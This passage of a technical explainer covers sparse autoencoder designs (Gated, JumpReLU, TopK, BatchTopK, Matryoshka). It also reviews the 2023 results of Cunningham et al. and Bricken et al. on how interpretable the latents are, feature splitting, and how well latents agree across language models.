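| JumpReLU, threshold of 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| TopK, one latent per token | 1 | 0 |

The bias removes the false activation but also reduces the true one by the same amount. Most later designs avoid this by computing whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active.

The *Gated* autoencoder of 2024 uses one weighted sum to decide whether a latent fires and another to set its strength, and it applies the L1 penalty only to the first. An on-off decision would give training no gradient, so the penalty acts on the positive values of the first sum. An additional loss trains those values to reconstruct the input well on their own. The two sums share an encoder direction and differ only in scale and bias.

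Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated autoencoders produced unbiased reconstructions and matched the accuracy of ordinary autoencoders with about half as many active latents. Each training step of a Gated autoencoder can take 50 percent more computation, so they gave the ordinary autoencoders 50 percent more latents to make the comparison fair.

To test how much of the gain came from correcting shrinkage, they also froze the directions of an ordinary autoencoder and refitted only the strengths of its latents. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the improvement. The rest had to come from better encoder or decoder directions, so the L1 penalty seems to distort a latent's directions as well as its strength.

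The *JumpReLU* autoencoder gives each latent a threshold. A weighted sum below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. A Gated autoencoder with shared directions is mathematically equivalent, but JumpReLU training is simpler because it replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. The total penalty is therefore proportional to L0, the number of latents active on a token. Because the penalty doesn't depend on how strongly a latent is active, it doesn't push activations down.

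The threshold is hard to train because a small change to it usually leaves every output unchanged, so the gradient is zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the effect of changing the threshold by using the tokens whose weighted sum falls within a narrow window around it. Raising the threshold would switch the latent off on some of these tokens. Each time this happens, the sparsity penalty falls by $\lambda$ but the reconstruction error rises. For a single latent aligned with its feature, switching off an activation of size $\theta$ adds $\theta^2$ to the error. The threshold therefore settles where $\theta^2 = \lambda$, and the value of 0.4 in the table corresponds to $\lambda = 0.16$.

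"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents in each autoencoder. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations more accurately than Gated autoencoders and at least as accurately as TopK ones. JumpReLU and TopK both produced more latents that fire on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated autoencoders did. These latents tended to be less interpretable, but there were fewer than 80 of them, or less than 0.06 percent of the dictionary.

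*TopK* keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Training minimises only the reconstruction error and, in practice, the auxiliary loss for dead latents. Dropping the penalty removes the cause of shrinkage, and setting $k$ lets researchers choose L0 directly instead of searching for the $\alpha$ that produces it. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed better than ReLU autoencoders at the same sparsity, and that its advantage grew with the number of latents.

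The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however complicated it is. With $k = 2$ in the example above, the false activation of 0.3 returns. *BatchTopK*, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With 8,192 vectors and an average of 50 latents per vector, it keeps the 409,600 largest activations in the batch, so a complicated token can use more than 50 latents and a simple one fewer.

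None of these changes removes the incentive to merge features. If two features always fire together, merging their latents halves the number of active latents needed to represent them, from two to one. In the earlier example, merging reduced the L1 penalty by only 29 percent, so the incentive is stronger when the penalty counts active latents.

More accurate reconstruction at a given sparsity is also weak evidence that the latents match the network's features. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation vector, but it would reveal no structure. Experiments on synthetic data test recovery more directly, because the experimenter builds in the features and knows what they are.

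*Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, target feature absorption. They order the latents and train several nested dictionaries at once. For example, the first 1,000 latents have to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, and so do the first 4,000 and the full set. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for code but none for Python, the code latent has to fire on Python as well. More specific latents, such as one for Python, can then appear further down the order without replacing the code latent.

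Dead latents remain a problem for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic-data benchmark, found more dead latents when only about 15 latents were active per token, even with the auxiliary loss. Matryoshka autoencoders had the most. Many of these latents still fired, but so rarely that the usual test counted them as dead. *SynthSAEBench* attributes this to training getting stuck in poor solutions.

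TopK is the most popular of these designs, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026). BatchTopK and Matryoshka are also in current use, and *Aligned Training* still uses the plain ReLU autoencoder as its main test case. Nelson and colleagues use a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations regardless of sign. The standard version allows only positive activations, so a dictionary often needs two latents for a single axis, one for each direction.

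All these designs still compute their activations with a single matrix multiplication followed by a simple rule for which latents fire. Nelson and colleagues suspect that such an encoder is too limited to find the best sparse description of a vector, even when the dictionary is right. Bricken and colleagues wanted a weak encoder so that it would not extract features the network cannot read. A more powerful encoder might describe the activation vectors better but would lose that safeguard.

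## What did Cunningham et al. report in 2023?

Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders mostly on the residual streams of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Pythia is a family of openly available models built for research. The smaller model has 6 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and a stream of 1,024. They used text from the Pile, a large public collection.

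Cunningham et al. claim that the latents are easier to explain than directions from other methods and allow more precise edits to the model's behaviour on one task. They also examine a few latents in detail. They first posted the paper in September 2023. The version published at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, lists Robert Huben first, so other papers may cite the work as Huben et al. Both versions have the same abstract and main claims.

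### Scoring an explanation

A dictionary can have thousands of latents, which is too many to check by hand. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used an automated procedure that researchers at OpenAI had developed for neurons. For each latent, it has five steps:

1. Take one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Record how strongly the latent fires on every token, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
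2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show five of them to GPT-4, along with the activations, and ask it to explain when the latent fires.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and ask it to predict the latent's activation on every token of ten more fragments. Five are highly activating, and five are random fragments on which the activation varies.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the latent's *automated interpretability score*.
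5. Skip the latent if fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments show any variation in its activation.

GPT-3.5 made the predictions because the method needs the probabilities behind a model's answers, and OpenAI's public interface did not supply those for GPT-4.

Suppose the explanation is "legal terminology", the text is "the lawyer went to the court", and the predicted activations are 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 8. If the latent's real activations are exactly half as large, the score is still 1, because correlation does not depend on scale. If the latent fires only on "lawyer", the score is about 0.73.

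The paper lists the first five latents from layer 1 of Pythia-70M. Their order in the dictionary is arbitrary, so nobody picked them for their quality.

| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of personal names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
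| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The best of these explanations accounts for only about a third of the variance in its latent's activations (0.57 squared is 0.32), and the second doesn't help predict when its latent fires. The best explanation also describes a latent that responds to both the number 5 and people's names, which sounds polysemantic. An explanation can score well while listing several unrelated triggers, because the score measures how well it predicts the latent's activity.

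A low score can also result from a poor explanation. An earlier post about the project, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, describes an MLP latent that scored 0.38. GPT-4 explained it as the dollar sign in financial data, but it also fired on the pound and euro signs, so "currency symbols" would probably have scored better.

### Latents compared with other directions

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents from the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M. They compared these with 150 directions from each of four alternatives: the stream's own coordinates (the default basis), random directions, PCA and ICA. The autoencoders had 1,024 latents each, twice the dimension of the stream.

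In the early layers, the latents scored far higher on average than any alternative. But at layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and at layer 5, the last layer, they scored barely higher than the alternatives.

Cunningham et al. suggest two possible reasons for this. Sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or the scoring may be at fault. Later latents may represent more complex properties, and their effect on the model's output may explain them better than the text that triggers them, but GPT-4 was given only the text and the activations. Earlier work by the OpenAI group had also found that language models have difficulty spotting patterns that depend on the next or previous token. The closing-parenthesis latent described below supports the second reason, since it comes from the last layer and has an obvious effect on the output, but it is only one case.

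The tie with ICA is also less favourable to sparse autoencoders than it looks, because ICA had less data. It converged slowly, so Cunningham and colleagues ran it on about 4 million vectors from the residual stream. In the discussion of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, their post about the paper, one of them estimated that ICA had used 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders. He doubted that more data would help much, because ICA finds a limited number of directions and so cannot learn rare features, but accepted that a better-trained ICA might beat the one in the paper.

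The choice of fragments also affects the score. Ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and a random sample of that size would include few strong activations for most latents, so half the fragments are chosen for their high activations. But an explanation can score well on this mixture by only separating one kind of text from another. Suppose a direction's activation alternates between 8 and 10 throughout a passage full of numbers, and between 0 and 2 throughout a random passage. A model that predicts 9 for every token in the first passage and 1 for every token in the second achieves a correlation of 0.97, although it predicts none of the variation within either passage.

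*Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* reports that this happened in the first test on the residual stream, at layer 2, where the latents did no better on the mixed score than the stream's own coordinates. Some of those coordinates stayed high throughout passages made up largely of numbers, and the description "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to tell those passages from random ones. The latents beat every alternative on both highly activating and random fragments when the two were scored separately.

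The dictionaries in the later paper beat the coordinates on the mixed score. Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison using only random fragments. All the scores fell considerably, but the latents still outperformed the alternatives, most clearly in the early layers. A sparse latent seldom fires in a random fragment, so the random-only scores probably underestimate how well people could describe the latents.

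The comparison may also be unfair because the autoencoder's bias, which in practice is always negative, filters out weak interference, while PCA directions have no such threshold. To give PCA and ICA a similar advantage, Cunningham and colleagues let only a fixed number of directions be active on each token, equal to the average number of active latents in a comparable autoencoder. This accounted for at most a small fraction of the difference in scores. The earlier post also reported the reverse test, in which the bias was removed from the latents in an MLP layer. These latents still appeared to beat neurons and random directions on the mixed score, but they became almost useless for predicting activity in random fragments.

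These controls make it fairly safe to conclude that, in the early layers, the learned directions are easier to describe than the alternatives. They are much weaker evidence that the autoencoder has undone superposition. Cunningham and colleagues found similar average scores across dictionary sizes, even for dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions, which are too small to list more features than dimensions. They argue for larger dictionaries on the grounds that these reconstruct the activation vectors more accurately with latents of similar quality. The comparison also did not include a model with random weights, a control that *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later examined.

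One result in the earlier post bears more directly on whether the latents are real units. Latents with a near-identical counterpart in another dictionary scored higher than the rest. We would expect this if the stable latents matched features of the network, but the post suggests a less interesting explanation. The latents that match most closely across dictionaries have simple, very common triggers, such as the word "a", and common things are learned precisely in training.

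### Editing the answer on one task

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the latents also play a causal role in the model's computation. They used the *indirect object identification* task, which other researchers had already studied in detail. In this task, the model has to complete a text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the correct name, "Bob".

They paired each of these base sentences with a target sentence that had a different indirect object, for example "Vanessa" instead of "Bob". They ran the model on the target and saved the activation $\bar{c}_j$ of every latent at every token. Then they ran it on the base sentence up to the chosen layer and edited the residual stream at each token:

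$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, d_j$$

Here $x$ is the vector from the base sentence, $c_j$ is latent $j$'s activation on it, $d_j$ is the direction latent $j$ writes, and $F$ is the set of latents they chose to patch. If latent $j$ in $F$ has activation 2 on the base sentence and 5 on the target, the edit adds $3d_j$ to $x$. The rest of the model then runs as usual on the edited vectors.

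They measured success by the *KL divergence* between the edited model's next-token probabilities and the model's probabilities on the target sentence. It is zero when the two sets are identical. They ordered the latents with an algorithm called Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), using averages over 50 examples, so that patching each latent usually reduced the divergence by less than patching the one before. They then patched the first latent, the first two, and so on, and did the same with principal components, which had their own order.

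At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the sparse dictionaries needed fewer patches than PCA to reach a given divergence, and the total edit was smaller. A dictionary trained with no sparsity penalty ($\alpha = 0$) lacked these advantages, so they depended on the penalty.

However, the autoencoders could not take the divergence all the way to zero, and PCA could. The formula shows why. Write $\bar{x}$ for the vector from the target sentence, and $e$ and $\bar{e}$ for the parts of $x$ and $\bar{x}$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If we patch every latent, the result is

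$$x' = \bar{x} + (e - \bar{e})$$

The edit replaces everything the dictionary describes but leaves the unexplained part of the base sentence in place. A full set of principal components leaves nothing unexplained, so patching all of them gives exactly $\bar{x}$. Cunningham and colleagues found that a larger sparsity penalty raised the lowest divergence the dictionary could reach, so the sparsest dictionaries could not complete the change, although their edits were the most efficient.

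This experiment is good evidence that the latents lie along directions that matter to the model's output. It is weaker evidence that they are basic units, because any dictionary that concentrates the relevant change in a few directions will need few patches. Suppose the network stores "the name is Vanessa" and "this person is the recipient" as two features. A dictionary that wrongly merges them would score better on this measure than one that keeps them separate, because it can insert Vanessa as the recipient with one patch instead of two, and the total edit is the same size.

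PCA is also a weak baseline for this test, because most principal components are active to some degree on every token, so changing a name changes many of them a little. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) proposed a harder comparison, with dictionaries that researchers compute from the concepts relevant to a task.

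The result also covers only one task. Cunningham and colleagues expected it to hold for similar tasks, because the autoencoders weren't trained to favour any particular task, but said this needed further work.

### An apostrophe and a closing parenthesis

In their case studies, Cunningham and colleagues examined the text that activates individual latents and how the output changes without them. One latent fires mainly on apostrophes, though its weaker activations include other punctuation. When they ablated this latent, the logit for "s" fell most, as we would expect if the model uses the latent to predict the end of "let's" or a possessive. They lowered the activation vector along the latent's direction only until the latent stopped firing, which is a smaller change than removing the whole direction. About 12,000 other logits also fell, though their plot shows only changes larger than 0.1.

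The coordinate of the residual stream that best represented apostrophes was polysemantic. Apostrophes made up a large share of its highest activations but little of its middle and lower range. It was only the tenth most important coordinate for the apostrophe latent, and none of the nine more important coordinates had apostrophes among their top activations. The latent combined many coordinates into a direction much easier to describe than any of them.

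The latent doesn't fire on every apostrophe. Another fires on those in words such as "I'll", and a third on those in words such as "don't". Different tokens tend to follow these apostrophes, so the network might well store them separately. But a dictionary might also split one feature into three, and the histograms can't show which happened here.

The researchers chose the apostrophe latent from those most active on an apostrophe in a test sentence, so it isn't a random sample either. The most active latent mainly responded to a single coordinate with unusually large values. The second responded to apostrophes after O, as in "O'Brien", and they chose the third. They also describe latents for full stops, newlines, the word "the", and "if" in computer code. Token histograms work only for latents like these, which fire on a small set of tokens, so the method favours simple examples. *Sparse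 Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions* says the team also found latents for broader contexts, such as German or medical text.

A second case study connects latents in different layers. It starts from a latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M that is active inside parentheses. When the researchers converted its direction into logits, the highest-scoring tokens were all versions of a closing parenthesis. To find out what activates it, they

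1. found its maximum activation $M$ in their data,
2. sampled 20 contexts in which its activation was between $M/2$ and $M$,
3. ablated each latent in the previous layer in turn and reran the model, and
4. ranked those latents by how far the target's activation fell.

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the procedure on the most important latents, layer by layer, to produce a tree of causes. They interpret the earlier latents as detectors for text that comes before a closing parenthesis, such as dates, acronyms and certain phrases.

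The links in this tree are causal, because each ablation passes through the model's own layers. The labels on the latents are human interpretations, which the procedure doesn't test. Removing latents one at a time can also miss causes. If either of two latents is enough to activate the target, removing one changes little, so both will rank low. Because the 20 contexts come from the top half of the target's activation range, the tree may not explain its weaker activations.

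The team also tried to find such links using only the model's weights. They passed latent directions from layer 4 through the next MLP and compared the results with the latents in layer 5, but found no meaningful connections. They suspected this failed because a latent's direction on its own is unlike the vectors the MLP normally receives. The latents therefore seem to describe the model's activations on real text better than they describe the weights that produce those activations.

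### What the reconstruction leaves out

When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's *perplexity* on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 25 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The rise to 40 adds $\ln(40/25)$, or 0.47, to the loss, which is a large increase for replacing one layer's output. The latents therefore omit information that the model uses for its predictions, even if they are easy to describe.

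*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions* also states that the team had not found all the features. The post includes preliminary results on GPT-2 small, where the gap in perplexity was only 2.6 after the researchers trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's output as well as its activations. Because this was a different model, the smaller gap doesn't show how much of the loss in Pythia came from the training objective. The researchers also considered the possibility that some of the missing information is not stored linearly. If so, the tokens with the largest gap would be concrete counterexamples to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis.

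Cunningham et al. also varied the sparsity penalty and plotted the average number of active latents against the share of variance left unexplained. If every activation vector combined about 20 features of similar strength, we might expect the curve to bend near 20, because with fewer active latents the autoencoder would have to leave out real features, and more would add little. The curve had no such bend. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

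The inference is weak because the curve could be smooth even if a correct list exists. The L1 penalty removes the weakest features first. If features vary widely in strength, raising the penalty gradually removes them a few at a time, so the curve has no sharp bend even if every latent has exactly the right direction. The number of features present may also differ greatly from token to token, which would blur a bend in the average. A sharp bend would have been good evidence for a particular level of sparsity, but its absence does not settle whether a correct list exists.

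The method worked worst on the MLP layers. With the right sparsity penalty, the dictionary for the residual stream could grow to at least four times the number of dimensions before latents began to die. In the MLP layers, many latents were dead even without a sparsity penalty, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the problem to the MLP's nonlinear function, which leaves much of the space of possible activation vectors unused, so a latent can easily get stuck in a region where it hardly ever fires.

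Many of the MLP latents that stayed active were still easier to explain than neurons. But the comparison used a dictionary with only as many latents as neurons, and in most MLP layers the researchers could not reliably train a larger one whose latents stayed active. The paper's claim to have resolved superposition therefore depends on its residual stream results. Bricken and colleagues studied an MLP layer instead. Huben's *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* describes the two independent projects as a form of replication.

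## What did Bricken et al. report in 2023?

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to an MLP, the kind of layer Cunningham and colleagues had the most trouble with, but in a much simpler network. Their transformer had one layer, with 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream of only 128 numbers. They overtrained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, hoping to give it cleaner representations. They also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights, to see whether the same latents would appear in both.

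In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation, which makes the effect easy to measure. But the researchers acknowledge that a network whose output depends almost linearly on its neurons is more likely to store features linearly, so the results may not carry over to deeper models.

Bricken et al. trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 8 billion activation vectors. Most of their analysis concerns one run, A/1, which has 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. They excluded both groups, which left 3,636 latents, or about seven per neuron.

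Bricken et al. found no single number that measured how good a dictionary was. They tried measuring the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, expecting the best dictionary to need the least. But dictionaries with hundreds of active latents per token sometimes scored better than sparser ones, and the scores did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. So they relied on reading examples, counting how many latents were alive and how often they fired, checking the reconstruction error, and testing the method on toy problems with known answers.

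### A latent for Arabic script

The most detailed case study is a latent that fires on Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. To test it, Bricken and colleagues needed a way to recognise the script without using the latent. Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, so a simple program can detect them. For a string of text $s$, the researchers calculated

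$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The left side measures how much more probable the string is in Arabic script than in the data as a whole, and Bayes' rule gives the right side. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens. A string entirely in Arabic characters has $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s) = 1$, so its score is $\ln(1/0.0013)$, or about 6.6. If the string contains any other character, the program sets that probability to $10^{-10}$, and the score drops to about −16.

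Arabic script makes up 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires, more than 600 times its overall rate. The share rises from 25 percent when the latent is barely active to 98 percent when its activation is above 5. The weak activations are much less specific, but they also have less effect on the output. If we weight each token by the latent's activation, most of the total comes from Arabic script.

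The latent also misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" (the Arabic equivalent of "the"), which a different latent fires on. Many Arabic characters take two tokens each, and the latent typically fires only on the second, while another latent covers the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the script detector was 0.74. Both false alarms and misses lower this figure. So "Arabic script" is a good description of what makes this latent fire strongly, but several latents in the dictionary cover the script between them.

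The researchers estimated the latent's effect on the output by multiplying its direction by the weights between the MLP and the logits, approximating the normalisation step. This gives one weight for each vocabulary token, and a positive weight means that the latent makes that token more likely. Most weights were close to zero, but a small separate group of tokens had much higher weights, mainly Arabic characters and the bytes that often begin them. The autoencoder never used the output weights in training, so this agreement is good evidence that the latent reflects more than a pattern in the text.

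The effect could still be smaller than the weights imply. The latent's activations might be too small to matter, other parts of the network might already have made Arabic tokens very unlikely, or the approximation might be poor. Bricken and colleagues therefore ablated the latent by subtracting $c_i d_i$, its activation times its direction, from the activation vector at every token. This leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In one example, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while its prediction of a full stop improved.

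To test the reverse, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and fixed the latent at the highest activation they had observed. The model then produced Arabic text, as Bricken reports in his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*.

None of the 512 neurons responds specifically to Arabic script, as the latent does. The researchers checked the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly. Only one example across all the neurons contained Arabic script, and that neuron's other 19 were in English or Cyrillic. The latent's direction has coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. The three largest are negative, so activating the latent lowers those three neurons' activations in the reconstruction. The neuron that correlates best with the latent is the mixed-language one described earlier. Bricken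 and colleagues note that languages are natural candidates to share neurons because they rarely occur together.

The Arabic latent is therefore interpretable, and the network uses it. This does not show that the latent is one of the network's basic units, because the dictionary might have split a single Arabic-script feature into several latents, or it might have correctly separated several features.

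### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

The researchers ran similar tests on latents for DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew. For each one, they also looked for the latent in the second transformer whose activity matched it best.

| Latent | Correlation with the detector | Correlation with the best match in the second transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
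| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

A latent can correlate poorly with its detector because the detector is inaccurate. The DNA detector looks for unbroken strings of A, T, C and G, so it misses "TGG AGT" because of the space, while the latent still fires. Bricken and colleagues examined a sample of cases where the two disagreed, and the latent was indicating DNA in all but two. The base64 detector is too broad because it also responds to hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F and have a latent of their own. For Hebrew, as for Arabic, a second latent covers the first byte of split characters.

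In each case, the tokens that the latent makes more likely fit its description. The best-correlated neuron has a correlation of only 0.18 with the base64 latent and 0.10 with the Hebrew latent. Bricken and colleagues claim more broadly in their abstract that single neurons do not reveal most of the properties the latents represent, such as legal language and nutrition statements.

Bricken and colleagues say they picked these four latents for being easy to analyse, so the sample is not representative. A program can recognise Hebrew, but it would be much harder to write one that recognises text about fantasy games, which another latent responds to.

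### Rating a typical latent

To find out how interpretable the other latents are, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, he looked at examples of its activity and the tokens it made more likely, formed an interpretation, and scored it as follows.

| What he rated | Points |
|---|---|
| His confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
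| How well it fitted the most active tokens | 0–5 |
| How well it fitted the tokens made more likely | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens did not fit, whether their effects were clearly separate in size | 0–1 |
| How specific it was | 0–3 |

The maximum was 14, because a unit with full marks on the third line could not score on the fourth.

Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you see only their strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals, sampled from all of them, and scored each interval separately. They considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about what the median neuron represented.

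The gap is too large to dismiss as noise, but it depends on the judgement of a single author, who had helped design the scoring. Weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some latents may point at a slight angle to the feature they should match. We would expect such a latent to fire strongly on the right feature and weakly on others that overlap with its direction.

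They also ran an automated test like the one Cunningham and colleagues used. The language model Claude 2 wrote an explanation of each unit, then used it to predict the unit's activations on 60 new passages of nine tokens each. The passages covered the whole range of activation and included random text. Some also showed the tokens that most activated the unit in other contexts, so an explanation that named only a token would lead to wrong predictions. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations, which measures how closely their orderings match. Latents scored significantly higher than neurons.

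This advantage depends on how the passages are weighted. The passages contained far more of each latent's triggers than ordinary text does, so the researchers also calculated a score that corrected for this. For a latent that fires on one token in 10,000, the 90 tokens in the ten random passages get a weight of 1 each, while the other 450 tokens together get less than 0.05, so nearly all the weight is on text where the latent doesn't fire. With this correction, many latents scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less.

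Bricken and colleagues argue that the corrected score rewards explanations for describing when a latent doesn't fire and severely penalizes even a few false alarms. This objection is reasonable, but it also means that the uncorrected result measures how well explanations distinguish a latent's triggers from a selection of other text. An explanation that does this well may still predict too many activations in ordinary text.

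A separate test measured how well the explanations also fitted the latents' effects on the output. For each latent or neuron, Claude saw the explanation and 100 vocabulary tokens, half of them random and half from those the unit made more likely, and judged which could plausibly come next. Its mean accuracy was 74 percent for latents and 58 percent for neurons, and its median accuracy was 74 and 53 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

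This evidence that a latent's triggers and effects are linked is weaker than it first appears, because Claude had also seen the ten tokens that each unit promoted most when it wrote the explanations. The test left those ten out, but describing them in an explanation could still help Claude recognise similar tokens further down the list. The automated scores also need to be compared with scores from a network that has learned nothing, and Bricken and colleagues made this comparison by shuffling the transformer's weights.

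### How much of the layer the latents replace

A dictionary could consist of interpretable latents and still miss most of what the layer does. To measure this, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and calculated the share of the layer's contribution that survived:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

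Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the original model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with all the MLP's activations set to zero. A/1 recovered 79 percent. For example, if the original loss were 3.0 and zeroing the activations raised it to 4.0, the reconstruction would give a loss of 3.21.

The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents and the same sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5 percent. Using 32 times as many latents reduced the missing share from 21 percent to 5.5 percent. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, so each further improvement would take more latents than the last. Rarer latents kept appearing in their larger dictionaries, which suggests that even the largest was incomplete.

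The percentages probably overstate how much the latents capture, because a model with its MLP removed is a very poor baseline. In informal experiments, the researchers trained transformers from scratch with a small MLP and reached similarly high percentages. A reconstruction could therefore recover 79 percent of the loss while preserving only what a much smaller layer could have learned. The measure also includes every latent's contribution, interpretable or not.

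### One base64 latent becomes three

When Bricken and colleagues made the dictionary larger, some latents were replaced by several narrower ones. They called this *feature splitting*. The dictionary with 512 latents has one for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. A larger dictionary, A/1, has three that together cover the same tokens. One of them fires more on letters and another fires more on digits, and both predict more base64.

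The digit latent gives much less support to a digit as the next character than the letter latent does. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. The tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token implies that the next character is not a digit. This holds even in random base64, where the characters follow no pattern.

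The third latent had no obvious rule at first. The researchers first noticed that it responded particularly strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded its strongest examples and found ordinary text in ASCII, the standard code for unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. None of the strongest examples for the other two latents contained such text.

A network can tell base64-encoded text from other base64 data by the first character in each group of four. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, and an ASCII byte always begins with a zero bit, so in encoded text that first character must come from the first half of the base64 alphabet. Encoded images and random data do not have this restriction. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for this distinction.

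The next dictionary, with 16,384 latents, has many more for base64. Latents for technical writing split in a similar way. A latent for "the" in mathematical text, which predicts general words such as "denominator" and "theorem", splits into more specific ones. One for machine learning predicts "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra and topology predicts "quotient" and "subgroup". The latents do not form a simple tree, because they can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

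Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find some ideal list of features. Many of these features would cluster in similar directions, and a small dictionary would summarise each cluster with one broad latent. On this view, choosing the right dictionary size matters less than it might seem, since a small dictionary gives a coarser but still accurate description.

The clusters also changed how the researchers understood superposition. The digit and letter latents have similar directions, whereas the toy models had suggested that feature directions spread out roughly evenly, like the corners of the pentagon. Bricken and colleagues think the directions are similar mainly because the latents predict almost the same tokens.

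Splitting is harder to interpret when it produces combinations. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts. The L1 penalty may have created them, as in the earlier example of a physics text. But Bricken and colleagues suspect that some are real, because combinations would let the network make sharper predictions. If "the" and "physics" are separate features, their effects on the logits add up. Suppose the first raises the logits of all nouns by 2 and the second raises those of all physics vocabulary by 2. The logit of "Lagrangian" then rises by 4 after "the" in a physics text, but the network would need a dedicated feature to raise it further for that combination alone.

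This explains why a network might benefit from storing the combinations, but it does not show that this network stores them. Bricken and colleagues also consider that some features may form continuous families. In that case, splitting might never end, and there would be no correct number of features to find.

One latent can also lead to another through the text the model generates. In the smallest dictionary, one latent fires on words in capitals and predicts an underscore, and another fires on the underscore and predicts more capitals, so together they can produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. One of the larger dictionaries has a sequence of latents that reproduces part of a standard phrase from software licences, which the model had probably seen many times in training. Bricken and colleagues compare these systems to *finite state automata*, simple machines that move between a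 fixed set of states. The latents form these systems only because one predicts text that activates another, not because the network learned them as a group.

### Agreement between two transformers

Finding the same latents in another network would be evidence that they are not accidents of one training run. For each latent in A/1, Bricken and colleagues found the latent in the second transformer's dictionary whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two transformers' neurons in the same way. This comparison favored the latents, since each had about eight times as many candidate matches as a neuron did. Still, the four chosen latents each had a match with a correlation of 0.85 or higher, and the matches fired on the same kind of text.

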